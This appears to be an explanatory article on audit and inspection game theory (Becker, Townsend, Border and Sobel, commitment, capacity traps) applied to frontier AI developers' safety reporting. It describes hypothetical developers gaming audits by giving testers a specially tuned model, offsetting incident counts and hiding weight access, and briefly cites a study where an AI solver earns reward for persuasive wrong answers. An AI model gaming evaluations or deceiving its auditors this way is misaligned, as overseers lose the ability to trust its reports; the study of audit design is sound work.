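# Designing costly audits when the audited firm chooses how to misreport, with application to frontier AI developers

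## What is an audit game, and in what forms can a firm misreport?

An audit checks whether what someone has reported is true. Tax authorities audit returns, hospitals audit which employees opened which patient records, and arms inspectors audit declared stocks of nuclear material. Each check takes skilled people and time, so an auditor examines some claims and accepts the rest unchecked, and anyone who stands to gain by misleading the auditor can anticipate this. Economists and game theorists study this contest as an audit game, or as an inspection game in arms control. The theory also applies to the reports that developers of the most capable AI systems make about their own safety.

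The economic side of the subject goes back to Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). Becker treated an offender as somebody who weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the punishment, and asked how much a society should spend on catching offenders. Later work also treated the enforcer as a strategic player. *The Tax Compliance Game* argued that a theory of the taxpayer's decision alone is too narrow, because taxpayers and the tax authority respond to each other.

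### The players and the deterrence condition

In an audit game, a firm knows the truth and files a report, and an auditor sees the report and can pay to check it. A misreport is any report that gives the auditor a wrong impression, whether through a false figure, an omission or evidence prepared to mislead.

In the standard order of moves, the auditor first announces the probability that it will check each claim, and the firm sees this rule before deciding what to report. The auditor then selects claims at random using those probabilities, and the firm pays a penalty if a check finds a misreport. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, let the auditor move first because the other side can often learn the audit rule by watching, or because the auditor publishes it. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, use the same order for welfare claims.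 Their example is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit open only to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency fixes the fraction of claims it will check, and applicants then choose what to declare.

Four quantities describe the firm's choice:

- g is the gain, what the firm earns from a misreport that nobody finds.
- p is the audit probability, the chance that the auditor checks a given claim or report.
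- d is the detection rate, the chance that an audit finds a misreport that is there.
- F is the penalty in the widest sense, the firm's total loss on detection: the fine, any gain it has to give back, and other losses such as departing customers.

A firm that misreports collects g. With probability p × d an audit both takes place and succeeds, and the firm loses F. Its expected profit from misreporting is therefore g − p × d × F, against zero for honesty, and the misreport does not pay when

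p × d × F ≥ g.

This is the deterrence condition. If g = $10 million, F = $50 million and d = 1, the auditor needs to audit one report in five (p = 10/50). Over five misreports, the firm would on average gain $10 million five times and lose $50 million once, for a net gain of zero.

Papers account for a firm's gains and losses differently, which can mislead readers. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a firm receives g if it escapes detection and −f if it is detected, so a detected firm loses the gain as well as paying the fine. In the notation used here, F = g + f, so when g = 10, a total loss of 50 corresponds to a fine of 40. In that paper's model, detection also ends the firm's chance of profiting from later violations, and F should include that loss too.

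At an audit probability of exactly one in five, the firm is indifferent, and models differ in what they assume an indifferent firm does. Das and colleagues assume it does whatever is worst for the agency. In one of their examples, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4, so g = 1 and the critical audit probability is one in four. At that probability the agency can count on a payoff of only 1/4, but at a slightly higher one everybody tells the truth and the payoff is close to 15/8. An auditor whose estimates of g and F contain any error would therefore want to audit with a probability somewhat above the estimated critical value.

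Detection is rarely certain, and p and d matter only through their product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and finds a deficiency in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. The chance of catching a given deficient control is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so F has to be a little over three times g. Over three yearly audits, the chance rises to 0.686 if the deficiency stays in place.

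The condition also assumes that the firm is indifferent between a one-in-five chance of losing 50 and a certain loss of 10. Becker's account allows for other attitudes to risk. A firm that dislikes gambles would stay honest at a somewhat lower p, while one that enjoys them would need a higher p.

### Why audits cost money, and what commitment means

If checking were free and perfect, the auditor could deter misreporting by checking everything and setting F just above g. Becker considered this policy and rejected it because catching people uses up resources. He reported that in 1965 the US spent about $500 on police and courts for each reported major felony and about $2,000 for each arrest. Economists use the term "costly state verification" for models in which the truth comes out only when somebody pays to verify it. An early example is Robert Townsend's 1979 model of an investor and a borrower.

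A firm that expects audits can still profit from misreporting, most simply because audits are costly. With the numbers above, an auditor with the budget to check only one report in ten imposes an expected loss of 5 on a misreport worth 10, so the firm misreports.

A less obvious reason applies even to an auditor with plenty of money. Suppose the auditor announces an audit rate of one in five, and the firm believes it and reports honestly. Audits then find no misreporting but still cost money, so the auditor is tempted to skip them. A firm that foresees this has no reason to stay honest. Commitment is the auditor's ability to fix an audit rule in advance and follow it even when checking no longer seems worth the cost.

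von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, pictures commitment as a roulette wheel whose odds the firm can verify and which settles, round by round, whether the inspector comes. With the wheel, the firm obeys the law for as long as the inspector has inspections left. Without it, both sides randomise, and some violations occur. For a single round, von Stengel's formula gives an inspection probability of g/F when detection is certain, the same one in five with or without commitment. Commitment changes what the firm does.

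Suppose the auditor cannot commit to an audit rate, an audit costs it 2, and an undiscovered misreport costs it 20 (both figures are invented). If the auditor thinks fewer than one report in ten is false, auditing costs more than it saves, so it stops. If it thinks more than one in ten is false, it audits everything. In equilibrium, the firm misreports one time in ten and the auditor checks one report in five, and neither can do better by changing. *Project Financing when the Principal Cannot Commit* reaches the same kind of result for lending, where an entrepreneur does best to lie about the project's return with some probability. *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) also lets the auditing side write the contract, and finds more auditing without commitment than with it.

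Real auditors find it hard to commit to an audit policy. Ahmadzadeh (2024), in *Costly state verification with Limited Commitment*, points out that to enforce a promise to audit, a court would have to verify that the auditor broke it. This is especially difficult when the promise was to audit at random, because a single unaudited report is consistent with an audit rate of either one in five or zero. An auditor that deals with many firms can build a reputation for auditing at a steady rate, though Ahmadzadeh adds that this requires further assumptions. Another option is to delegate the audits to someone with different incentives. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, showed for income tax that a government can do as well as under full commitment by delegating audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly observable totals.

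An auditor should commit to an audit probability but keep the audit dates private. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate firms that report twelve times and know that every third report will be audited. One of these firms tells the truth in the four audited rounds and inflates its figure in the other eight. The average audit probability is one in three, but it is zero in every round where the firm lies. If the auditor instead draws the dates at random and keeps them private, the firm no longer knows when it can lie safely. Hiding the audit probability itself is riskier, because firms respond to the probability they believe they face. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) replaces the audit probability p in its version of the deterrence condition with the firm's belief about p, so a firm that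 underestimates p is deterred less, even if the auditor is diligent.

### The forms of misreport

So far the firm has only decided whether to misreport, but in practice it also decides how. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat this choice as central to the subject, since an inspector works from data that someone hiding an illegal act can manipulate.

A hypothetical AI developer files a yearly compliance report with three parts: a test score showing the share of dangerous requests that its model refuses, a list of the year's safety incidents, and a security statement that only twelve employees can copy the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained system. All figures given for this developer, here and below, are also hypothetical.

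The simplest way to misreport is to give a false figure. For example, a developer might report that its model refuses 97 per cent of dangerous requests when it actually refuses 91 per cent. An auditor who reruns the test will see the gap.

A firm can misreport by omitting information, even if everything it does report is true. For example, a developer could leave three incidents off its incident list. To find them, the auditor might have to read through internal logs without knowing which days to check.

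With an offsetting entry, the developer misreports one item and alters a second so that the total stays correct. Suppose it had eleven serious incidents and thirty minor ones, but reports eight serious and thirty-three minor. The total of forty-one still matches the customer-support records, so an auditor who checks only totals finds nothing wrong. To catch the misreport, an auditor has to read individual incidents and judge how serious they were.

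The developer can also spend money on concealment, which lowers the detection rate for a misreport it has already chosen. Suppose contractors can copy the weights too, contrary to the security statement, and the developer moves their access to a separate system that deletes its logs after a week. The statement is as false as before, but an audit is less likely to reveal that. Ahmadzadeh mentions a related model by Palonen and Pekkarinen in which a firm pays to make verification itself less likely, which lowers p.

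Finally, the developer can give the testers a special version of the model, tuned to refuse, while customers use another. The testers run an accurate test and correctly record a result of 97 per cent. This is falsification, which means altering what goes into a test so that an accurate test returns a misleading result. Rerunning the test does not help, because the second run would use the same altered input.

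Actual reports contain subtler variations on these forms. One of Burnat and Davidson's simulated firms reports the value from two rounds earlier, which hides recent bad news. Another computes five estimates of the same quantity and reports the highest, although each estimate might be defensible on its own. With the spread they assume, picking the highest of five adds about 0.047 to the figure on average (by standard results for the normal distribution), nearly as much as the flat 0.05 that another of their firms adds to the true value. They do not claim to know how often real firms do any of this.

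### When the firm chooses the form

The deterrence condition derived above uses a single detection rate, d, which is reasonable only if the firm has one way to misreport. If there are several, the detection rate depends on which one the firm picks.

Under Burnat and Davidson's audit rule, d can vary sharply with the size of the reported sample. Their auditor knows the true value and flags a report only if the gap between the two exceeds a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the true rate is 0.35 and the firm reports 0.40. If the report rests on 1,000 cases, the margin is about 0.03 and the audit flags the gap of 0.05. If the firm cuts the sample to 100 cases, the margin widens to about 0.10 and the same gap passes, so d falls from one to zero.

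Suppose every form of misreporting brings the hypothetical developer a gain of 10 and carries a penalty of 50. The auditor checks one report in five, having calculated that this is enough to deter false figures. Concealment costs the developer 2 and halves the detection rate of a false figure.

| Form | Detection rate d | Expected penalty at p = 0.2 | Expected profit | Audit probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
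| False figure | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.2 |
| False figure with concealment | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 0.32 |
| Omission | 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Offsetting entry | 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Evidence prepared for the test | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | none is enough |

The auditor calculated correctly for the false figure, and the developer will not submit one. It will instead prepare the evidence and expect to earn 9. Even auditing every report would raise the expected penalty for that form of misreporting to only 5.

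When the firm can misreport in several forms, the condition p_i × d_i × F_i ≥ g_i must hold for every form i, with any spending on concealment subtracted from the gain. In Das and colleagues' model, a dishonest applicant plays the firm's role and submits the false claim with the highest payoff after expected penalties. Audits in this model always succeed, so d is the same for every claim, while gain, penalty and audit probability can differ. Blocki and colleagues make the same simplification for an attacker choosing among targets.

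An auditor that estimates d from the misreports it has caught will mostly be measuring the forms that are easy to catch, and will set p too low for the others. If it responds to a series of false figures by checking figures more often, some firms will become honest and others will switch to forms it checks less, such as omissions or doctored evidence. This switch is called displacement.

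## How often must an auditor check when a firm can misstate only one figure?

A firm that can misstate only one figure cannot switch to misstating another when the auditor checks that figure more often, so there is no displacement. The auditor still has to choose an audit probability for each value the firm might report. Most models of this choice concern loans or taxes. In these models, the figure is a profit or an income, and an audit always reveals the truth (d = 1).

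### Checking every bad report

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, set out to explain why closely held firms issue bonds that pay a fixed amount unless the firm goes bankrupt, when investors and entrepreneurs could instead agree to share whatever a project earns. In the model, only the entrepreneur sees the project's return. The investor can verify it without error, but doing so uses up resources. Before anyone knows the return, the two agree on which returns will lead to verification and what the entrepreneur will pay in each case.

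All unverified returns must carry the same payment, because an entrepreneur who could choose among several payments would always choose the smallest. When a return is verified, the entrepreneur must pay less than that fixed payment, even with the cost of verification added, or the entrepreneur would never request verification. Townsend showed that the best contract of this kind verifies only returns below some cut-off, which makes it an ordinary debt contract. The entrepreneur either repays a fixed sum, say 60, or declares bankruptcy, and verification then establishes what is left. High returns need no checking, since nobody would lie in order to pay the full 60. Insurance with a deductible has the same structure, because the policyholder bears small losses and the insurer examines only claims for large ones.

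Under this contract, a given report either always triggers verification or never does. Townsend also showed that random verification can make the parties better off, and considered this a major criticism of the simpler scheme. If auditing one in five such reports keeps the firm honest, as in the earlier example, auditing all of them costs five times as much as necessary.

### Random audits and rebates

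*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) derives the best random audit scheme for a collector who wants money from somebody whose wealth it does not know. The paper's examples of collectors are a tax authority, a manager collecting profits from a division, and the brigands in Kurosawa's film who demand tribute from a village. For each level of wealth the other side might report, the collector announces a payment due at once, an audit probability, and a final payment that replaces the first if there is an audit. The model assumes that both sides care only about expected money, audits are perfect, the collector keeps its promises, and nobody can pay more than they own.

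Border and Sobel call a scheme efficient if no other scheme raises as much revenue with less auditing. In every efficient scheme, payments rise with reported wealth while the audit probability falls, reaching zero at the highest level. A firm can gain only by understating its wealth, so the scheme audits low reports most often, but only often enough to make some richer firm indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

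A less expected result is that a firm gets money back when an audit confirms its report, so honest firms would welcome an audit. Suppose a firm owns either 10 or 30, and the auditor wants to collect 20 from a rich firm and an average of 5 from a poor one (the figures are invented). It can do this with or without a rebate:

| Scheme | Payment due on a report of 10 | Payment if an audit confirms the report | Rich firm's gain from lying (g) | Rich firm's loss if caught (F) | Audit probability needed |
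|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rebate | 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 0.6 |
| Full rebate | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |

In both schemes, a firm caught lying loses everything. Without a rebate, a rich firm that claims to be poor pays 5 instead of 20, and an audit would take its remaining 25. With a rebate, it pays 10 up front and never gets it back, so its gain from lying falls from 15 to 10. A poor firm also pays 10 but gets it all back half the time, so it pays 5 on average. The auditor collects the same revenue with a sixth fewer audits.

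Bigger rebates would allow still rarer audits. In one of Border and Sobel's examples, revenue after audit costs can get arbitrarily close to 9/8 but never reach it, because a larger reward paid less often always does slightly better. They rule out such schemes by forbidding the collector to make a net payment to the firm. At some point, a firm would stop believing a promise of an enormous reward.

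Border and Sobel's firm is also indifferent to risk. According to Ahmadzadeh's summary, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) showed that random verification can arise with a risk-averse borrower too.

### The audit rate when the penalty is proportional

If the penalty is proportional to the tax evaded, the audit rate is easy to calculate. Let the tax rate be t, and suppose that a firm with income x reports only r. It evades t(x − r), and this is its gain g. Suppose also that detection costs the firm m times the evaded tax in total, so that F = m × t(x − r). The deterrence condition becomes

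p × m × t(x − r) ≥ t(x − r).

The evaded tax cancels, leaving p ≥ 1/m, so an audit probability of 1/m deters understatement of any size. If audits find only a share d of misreports, the required audit probability is 1/(m × d).

A firm that must pay the missing tax plus a fine of three times that amount faces m = 4, so the auditor checks one report in four. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, a firm that hides $40,000 of income saves $12,000 and risks a one-in-four chance of paying $48,000, so its expected payment is also $12,000. A firm that hides $1,000 saves $300 and risks $1,200, for an expected payment of $300. The auditor therefore does not need to guess how much a firm is hiding before choosing the audit rate.

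An auditor may not be able to afford one audit in four. *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing* (Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet, 2012) describes the rule that raises the most revenue on a limited budget, and credits it to Border and Sobel. The tax authority picks an income threshold, audits reports below it just often enough that no firm wants to report a false income in that range, and never audits other reports. Firms with incomes above the threshold then all report exactly the threshold, so audits never find an understated income.

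An authority with too few audits to deter all cheating can collect much more by auditing only firms that report incomes below a threshold than by spreading the same audits evenly. It does so even though firms with incomes above the threshold can then underreport without being audited. Suppose 1,000 firms have incomes spread evenly from 0 to 100, m = 4, and the authority has a budget of 100 audits. If it audits every firm with probability 0.1, well below the required 0.25, each firm does best to report nothing. The authority then collects four times the tax due from the tenth of firms it audits and nothing from the rest, which comes to 40 per cent of all the tax owed. If it instead sets the threshold at 40, about 400 firms report incomes below it, and 100 audits are just enough to check a quarter of them. Those firms report truthfully, the other 600 report 40, and the authority collects 64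 per cent of the tax owed.

### Becker's large fine and rare audit

Only the product of p and F matters to a firm that is indifferent to risk, so an auditor can save money by raising the fine and auditing less. With g = 10, a total loss of 1,000 requires auditing one report in 100, and a loss of a million requires auditing one in 100,000. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, credits Becker with the advice to set the fine equal to the offender's entire wealth and make detection correspondingly rare. Kaplow observes that the authority could deter everybody at negligible cost if fines had no upper limit.

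However, a firm's wealth limits the fine it can pay. If a firm has only 40 to lose, the auditor must check with a probability of at least 0.25 to deter a misreport worth 10, whatever fine the law allows. The same limit can lower the m in the 1/m rule. If a firm evades $12,000 and can lose at most $24,000, the effective m is 2, so the auditor has to check half of such reports instead of a quarter. Border and Sobel cap payments at the agent's wealth, which prevents their model from leading to tiny audit probabilities and huge penalties. They add that the law also restricts punishment, and give the example that the US Constitution prohibits the government from torturing tax evaders.

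Large fines also reduce welfare when people are risk averse, but only if somebody ends up paying them. In Kaplow's example, nine people in ten would gain 0.1 from a harmful act and one in ten would gain 1. Each act does harm of 1, and everyone starts with wealth of 12. Deterring the second group would require a detection probability of almost 4 per cent, and the enforcement costs Kaplow assumes would use up nearly all of the benefit. The authority therefore deters only the first group. The others keep offending and face a small chance of a ruinous fine, which they dislike because they are risk averse.

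The best policy in this example is a fine of 9.84 and a detection probability of 0.6 per cent, although the authority could have imposed a fine of about 11.9. By Kaplow's formula, the larger fine would have deterred the first group with a detection probability of about 0.44 per cent. The extra enforcement needed with the smaller fine is worth its cost because it reduces the risk to those who still offend. Kaplow finds that the maximum fine is best when enforcement is cheap enough to deter everyone, because then nobody pays it.

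Kaplow doubts that this argument explains very small fines, because raising them slightly would add almost no risk. The argument may also be weaker for large companies, whose shareholders can spread their risks, than for individuals. Another argument for fines below the maximum is that larger fines give a firm more reason to spend money on concealment.

### When the auditor cannot commit

So far the auditor has kept to its announced rule. Border and Sobel's rebates give it more reason to break that rule by skipping audits, because it must pay the firm a rebate whenever an audit confirms a report.

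The equilibrium without commitment, which the previous section gave for one example, can be worked out for other numbers too. Let c be the cost of an audit, B the auditor's benefit from a detection, and v the violation rate, meaning the share of reports that are false. In that example, g = 10, F = 50, c = 2, B = 20 and d = 1, and B consists entirely of harm that detection prevents. The payoffs are:

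| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reports honestly | firm 0, auditor −2 | firm 0, auditor 0 |
| Firm misreports | firm −40, auditor −2 | firm 10, auditor −20 |

No cell of the table is stable. If the firm is honest, the auditor prefers not to check. If the auditor does not check, the firm prefers to misreport. The auditor then prefers to check, which makes the firm prefer to be honest again. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise, which requires each to be indifferent between its two actions.

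The firm is indifferent when its gain equals its expected loss, g = p × d × F. The auditor is indifferent when the cost of an audit equals its expected benefit, c = v × d × B. Solving these gives

p = g/(d × F) and v = c/(d × B).

For the example, the formulas give the same rates as before, 20 per cent for audits and 10 per cent for misreports. The penalty F appears only in the formula for the audit probability, and the violation rate depends on the auditor's costs and benefits. Raising F from 50 to 100 therefore halves the number of audits and leaves the number of violations unchanged:

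| Per 100 reports | F = 50 | F = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 20 | 10 |
| Misreports | 10 | 10 |
| Misreports that go undetected | 8 | 9 |
| Cost of audits | 40 | 20 |
| Harm from undetected misreports | 160 | 180 |
| Auditor's total loss | 200 | 200 |

The auditor saves 20 on audits and loses 20 to the additional undetected misreport. If it could commit to an audit rate, it could check just over 20 of every 100 reports, deter all misreporting, and lose only about 40. The larger fine would reduce that loss to about 20. Becker's advice therefore saves money for an auditor that can commit, but in this example it saves nothing for one that can't.

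Other changes do reduce violations. Halving the cost of an audit halves the violation rate. Better detection lowers both the violation rate and the audit rate. If d fell to 0.5, both would rise, with the auditor checking 40 per cent of reports and the firm misreporting 20 per cent of the time.

### Do larger penalties really leave violations unchanged?

The claim that penalties do not affect violations depends on assumptions that can fail, including that B does not change with the penalty. If the auditor keeps part of the fine, or earns a reward that grows with it, a larger fine makes audits more attractive. If B rose from 20 to 40 in the example, the violation rate would fall from 10 to 5 per cent.

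The measured effect of a larger penalty also depends on when it is measured. Suppose F doubles while the auditor is still checking one report in five. A misreport now gains 10 and has an expected loss of 20, so firms stop misreporting. The auditor then finds no violations and checks less often. Once it checks fewer than one report in ten, misreporting is profitable again. A researcher who compared violations just before and just after the increase would find fewer violations, but one who came back several years later might find no effect.

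The two sides might also never settle at the equilibrium. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse the same kind of game between two AI models in training. One model, the solver, answers questions and may earn reward for a persuasive wrong answer. The other decides whether to audit the answer. In their equilibrium, as in the formulas above, a larger penalty for the solver reduces auditing and does not change the share of bad answers. But they also find that models that learn step by step generally do not converge to this equilibrium.

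Their auditor also bears a cost w whenever it challenges a good answer. With perfect audits, this raises the equilibrium violation rate from c/B to (c + w)/(B + w). In the running example, w = 4 would raise it from 10 per cent to 25 per cent. A regulator that attracts criticism each time it investigates an honest firm is in a similar position.

The game did not settle under fixed rewards, so Agarwal and colleagues had a third program keep adjusting both models' rewards during training. They report up to 52 per cent fewer false answers on programming problems. They changed both sides' incentives together and did not test the effect of increasing the penalty alone, so the dispute about penalties remains open.

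Di Porto and colleagues give a rare estimate of what an actual auditor loses by not committing to a rule. They studied INPS, the Italian agency that checks whether firms have paid their labour taxes. Many individual auditors make the agency's decisions, and the data were consistent with these auditors trying to catch as many cheating firms as possible. Auditors with that aim would soon stop following the threshold rule. Under that rule, firms that report below the threshold are honest, so auditors would have to audit firms above it to catch cheats.

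Di Porto and colleagues estimate that central enforcement of a threshold rule would increase INPS's revenue by about 5 per cent. They think the gain is small partly because the agency already collects more than 80 per cent of the maximum that any rule could raise. The estimate comes from fitting a model to audit records, which cover a small and unrepresentative group of firms, and nobody observed INPS under the alternative rule. Still, it is a reason not to treat the invented example, where commitment removes four-fifths of the auditor's loss, as typical.

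### Which commitments matter

An auditor may be able to keep some promises and not others. Ahmadzadeh studies a regulator that sets a pollution standard for a firm without knowing how clean the firm's technology is. The regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals how clean it is, but there are no fines. A firm that finds its standard too strict shuts down or leaves, and both sides then get nothing.

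A regulator with full commitment applies a common standard to the cleanest firms without inspecting them, inspects a middle group at random, and sets the dirtiest firms a standard that they will reject. Firms in the middle group whose reports prove true are rewarded with a looser standard than the regulator would like, similar to Border and Sobel's rebate. But the regulator would prefer to withdraw this reward after the inspection, so the scheme works only if the regulator can bind itself.

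Ahmadzadeh finds that a regulator that can commit to standards but not to inspections can still do as well as under the best scheme in which each report leads to an inspection either always or never. The regulator announces that a firm in the middle group will face an impossibly strict standard unless it is inspected, which leaves the regulator itself worse off if it skips the inspection. Suppose the firm's operation is worth 10 to the regulator and an inspection costs 3. Inspecting yields 7, while skipping the inspection drives the firm away and yields nothing, so the regulator inspects without having promised to.

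A regulator that commits only to inspections does no better than one that also commits to a standard, and sometimes does worse. Because it remains free to choose the standard, it will be tempted to relax it for dirty firms it had meant to exclude. To remove the temptation, it has to inspect some of these firms, even though it would have preferred to turn them away without paying for an inspection. If even the dirtiest firm is worth the cost of an inspection, the two kinds of commitment do equally well. Ahmadzadeh shows that the regulator then needs only to promise an inspection to any firm that asks for one.

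Ahmadzadeh's examples suggest that both situations occur. The US Environmental Protection Agency enforces standards written into federal law, but it cannot promise a steady rate of audits because Congress sets the agency's budget every year. In the first phase of the European Union's emissions trading system, from 2005 to 2007, verification was strict, but governments gave in to industry pressure and handed out so many free allowances that the carbon price fell almost to zero.

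*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) also studies audits on request. In its typical case, a division manager knows how much a project needs but wants to overspend. Headquarters can let the manager either spend freely up to a limit or request an audit and receive whatever amount the facts justify. Halac and Yared show that this rule is best when audits are cheap. When audits cost more, it may be better to audit only intermediate cases, but only if headquarters can stick to spending decisions that look wrong once it has the facts. If it cannot, a limit with audits on request is best whenever auditing is worthwhile.

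These results assume that audits are perfect and that the auditor controls what happens when no audit takes place. A licensing authority has that control if it treats unchecked applications as refused. A tax authority that accepts every unchecked return lacks it, and its situation is closer to the inspection game.

### What missed audits teach a firm

An auditor may be willing to check but lack the staff or access. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* models a firm that does not know whether its inspector is constrained or functioning. A constrained inspector audits at a low fixed rate, while a functioning one audits more often, and more often still if it makes an effort. With each period that passes without an audit, the firm thinks it more likely that the inspector is constrained.

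In one of the paper's numerical examples, g = 1, F = 5 and d = 0.9, so a firm that looks only at the current period violates when it expects an audit probability below about 0.22. The constrained inspector audits 2 per cent of the time, and the functioning inspector at full effort audits 80 per cent of the time. If the firm starts out thinking the two equally likely, it expects an audit with probability 0.41 and complies. One period without an audit multiplies the odds that the inspector is constrained by 0.98/0.20, or 4.9. The expected audit probability then drops to 0.15, which is below the threshold, so the firm violates.

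The paper calls this outcome a capacity trap. A functioning inspector expects violations and tries as hard as it can to audit, but the firm violates anyway because it doubts that the inspector is functioning. Extra effort cannot restore deterrence until an audit takes place, and each missed audit increases the firm's doubt.

A firm that cares about the future may wait longer before violating, since detection would also cost it the profit from later violations. The paper proves that a long enough run of missed audits leads to the trap in every equilibrium, provided that the inspector initially thinks it likely enough that the firm would violate if doing so were profitable. The proven run length is 61 missed audits for a firm that values next period's profit at half of this period's, and 575 for one that values it at nine-tenths. The trap is certain by then but could begin much earlier. The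 proof also relies on a constrained inspector auditing less often than a functioning one that makes little effort, because otherwise a missed audit might only mean that the inspector was not trying.

The same model favours a dependable minimum of audits over a high peak. Suppose the constrained inspector could audit 12 per cent of the time, and the functioning one at most 70 per cent. The initial average is still 0.41, but deterrence now survives the first missed audit:

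| Expected audit probability at full effort | Rates of 2% and 80% | Rates of 12% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| After one missed audit | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| After two missed audits | 0.05 | 0.18 |

An audit that finds nothing lowers the probability that the inspector is constrained, whereas a missed audit raises it. In the original example, a single clean audit at the start would cut that probability from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. The firm learns this only if it can see that an audit took place. Other firms facing the same inspector could also learn it if the inspector published its clean audits alongside the violations it found.

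## How should audits be divided when a firm can choose among several lies?

When a firm has several lies to choose from, the auditor cannot set each audit probability separately, because checking one lie more often makes the others more attractive by comparison. The best division of audits also depends on whether the auditor announces its audit rule first and firms respond, or a firm first settles on how often to lie and the auditor responds.

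### Making every lie pay the same

Das and colleagues let the auditor move first. In their model, a benefits agency pays an amount pay(k) to anyone who makes claim k. An honest claimant receives what they are entitled to. A dishonest one can make any claim on the list, and loses pen(k) if the agency audits it. A false claim k is therefore worth

pay(k) − p_k × pen(k),

whoever makes it. Call the value of the best false claim u. People entitled to more than u tell the truth, and people entitled to less than u lie.

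Suppose two false claims are worth different amounts. Nobody will make the less valuable one, so the agency is auditing it more than it needs to, and can cut those audits until both claims are worth the same. The same argument applies to every claim on the list, so the cheapest rule gives all lies the same value u. Setting the expression above equal to u and solving for the audit probability gives

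p_k = (pay(k) − u) / pen(k)

for every claim that pays more than u, and zero for the rest.

As an invented example, take four benefit levels and a penalty of 1,000 for any false claim:

| Claim | Audit probability if u = 100 | Audit probability if u = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 800 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The agency decides how much lying to accept when it chooses u. In the first column, it audits enough that even people entitled to only 100 gain nothing by lying. In the second, it audits less, and those people lie.

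At the exact probabilities in the first column, people entitled to 100 are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so under Das and colleagues' worst-case assumption they may all lie. For the same reason, the two-claim example described earlier has no exact optimum. The formula gives a critical probability of (2 − 1)/4 = 1/4, at which everyone may lie. Above 1/4, everyone is honest and the agency's payoff is (4 − p)/2, so the agency can always do better by moving p closer to 1/4.

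The agency can also influence which lie people tell, so if it cannot do enough audits to stop all lying, it can steer liars to the claim that does the least damage. Suppose it uses the second column, but audits claims for 800 slightly more often than the table says, and claims for 200 very occasionally. A false claim for 400 is then the best lie available, and everyone who lies will make it.

This makes the best policy easy to compute. The agency needs to consider only two things, the lowest entitlement whose holders stay honest and the claim the liars make. That leaves 16 candidate policies with four benefit levels and 100 with ten. The candidates depend only on payments and penalties, so the agency can list them without knowing the size of each group. If the mix of claimants changes unpredictably, it can try the candidates and gradually favour those that have worked well. Das and colleagues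 prove that over T rounds, the total shortfall against the best fixed policy grows only with the square root of T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

In this model, higher penalties never hurt the agency. As in Becker's argument for large fines, if every penalty doubles, the agency can halve every audit probability. The same people will then lie and pay as much in fines on average as before, provided they do not respond by spending more on hiding the truth.

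### When liars crowd into the same claim

An agency might hope to do better by choosing its audit probabilities after it sees the claims. If 30 per cent of people claim the top benefit when only 20 per cent should be entitled to it, the agency could audit more of those claims.

Das and colleagues find that such adaptive audits add nothing if the agency can buy as many audits as it wants at a fixed price. The result assumes that each claimant is too small to affect the totals, and that a larger claim does not raise the penalty by a greater proportion than the payment. A fine equal to the payment plus a fixed fee meets the second condition. Claimants respond only to the audit probabilities they end up facing, so a fixed rule can produce any behaviour that an adaptive rule can. An adaptive rule can still rule out bad outcomes when several outcomes are possible, for example by threatening to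 audit everybody if the totals look wrong. But a fixed rule can do almost as well by auditing with slightly more than the critical probability.

A limited number of audits creates a different problem, because the more people make the same false claim, the less likely each of them is to be caught. Suppose 1,000 people make claims in the example above, with 250 entitled to each benefit level. If everyone is honest, the probabilities in the first column require 25 + 75 + 175 = 275 audits, so a budget of 300 looks sufficient. But if all 1,000 people claim 800, the agency can audit only three in ten of them. A false claim is then worth 800 − 0.3 × 1,000 = 500 on average, which is more than any of the liars could get by being honest, so none of them has a reason to stop.

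By Das and colleagues' formula, the agency needs more than (800 − 400)/1,000 = 0.4 audits per person, or 400 in total, to rule this out. With that many audits, a false claim for 800 is worth less than an unaudited claim for 400, so people stop crowding at 800. An agency that budgets only for the audits it needs once its policy is working may therefore have too few to prevent this crowding.

### Lies that are harder to detect

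Das and colleagues' reasoning also extends to forms of misreport with different detection rates. If form i brings a gain of g_i and an audit detects it with probability d_i, it is worth g_i − p_i × d_i × F. Giving all forms the same value u then requires

p_i = (g_i − u) / (d_i × F).

One difference affects the cost. A benefits agency can see which claim a person has made, but an auditor reading a compliance report cannot see which form of misreport it contains, if any. The auditor has to decide how often to run each kind of check on every report. For the hypothetical AI developer, it might rerun a test to find a false figure, search internal logs to find an omission, or examine how the developer prepared the model for testing. With a new set of invented figures, deterring all three forms (u = 0) requires the following:

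| Form | Gain g | Detection rate d | Probability needed at F = 50 | Probability needed at F = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False figure | 10 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Omission | 8 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Prepared test | 10 | 0.2 | 1.00 | none is enough |

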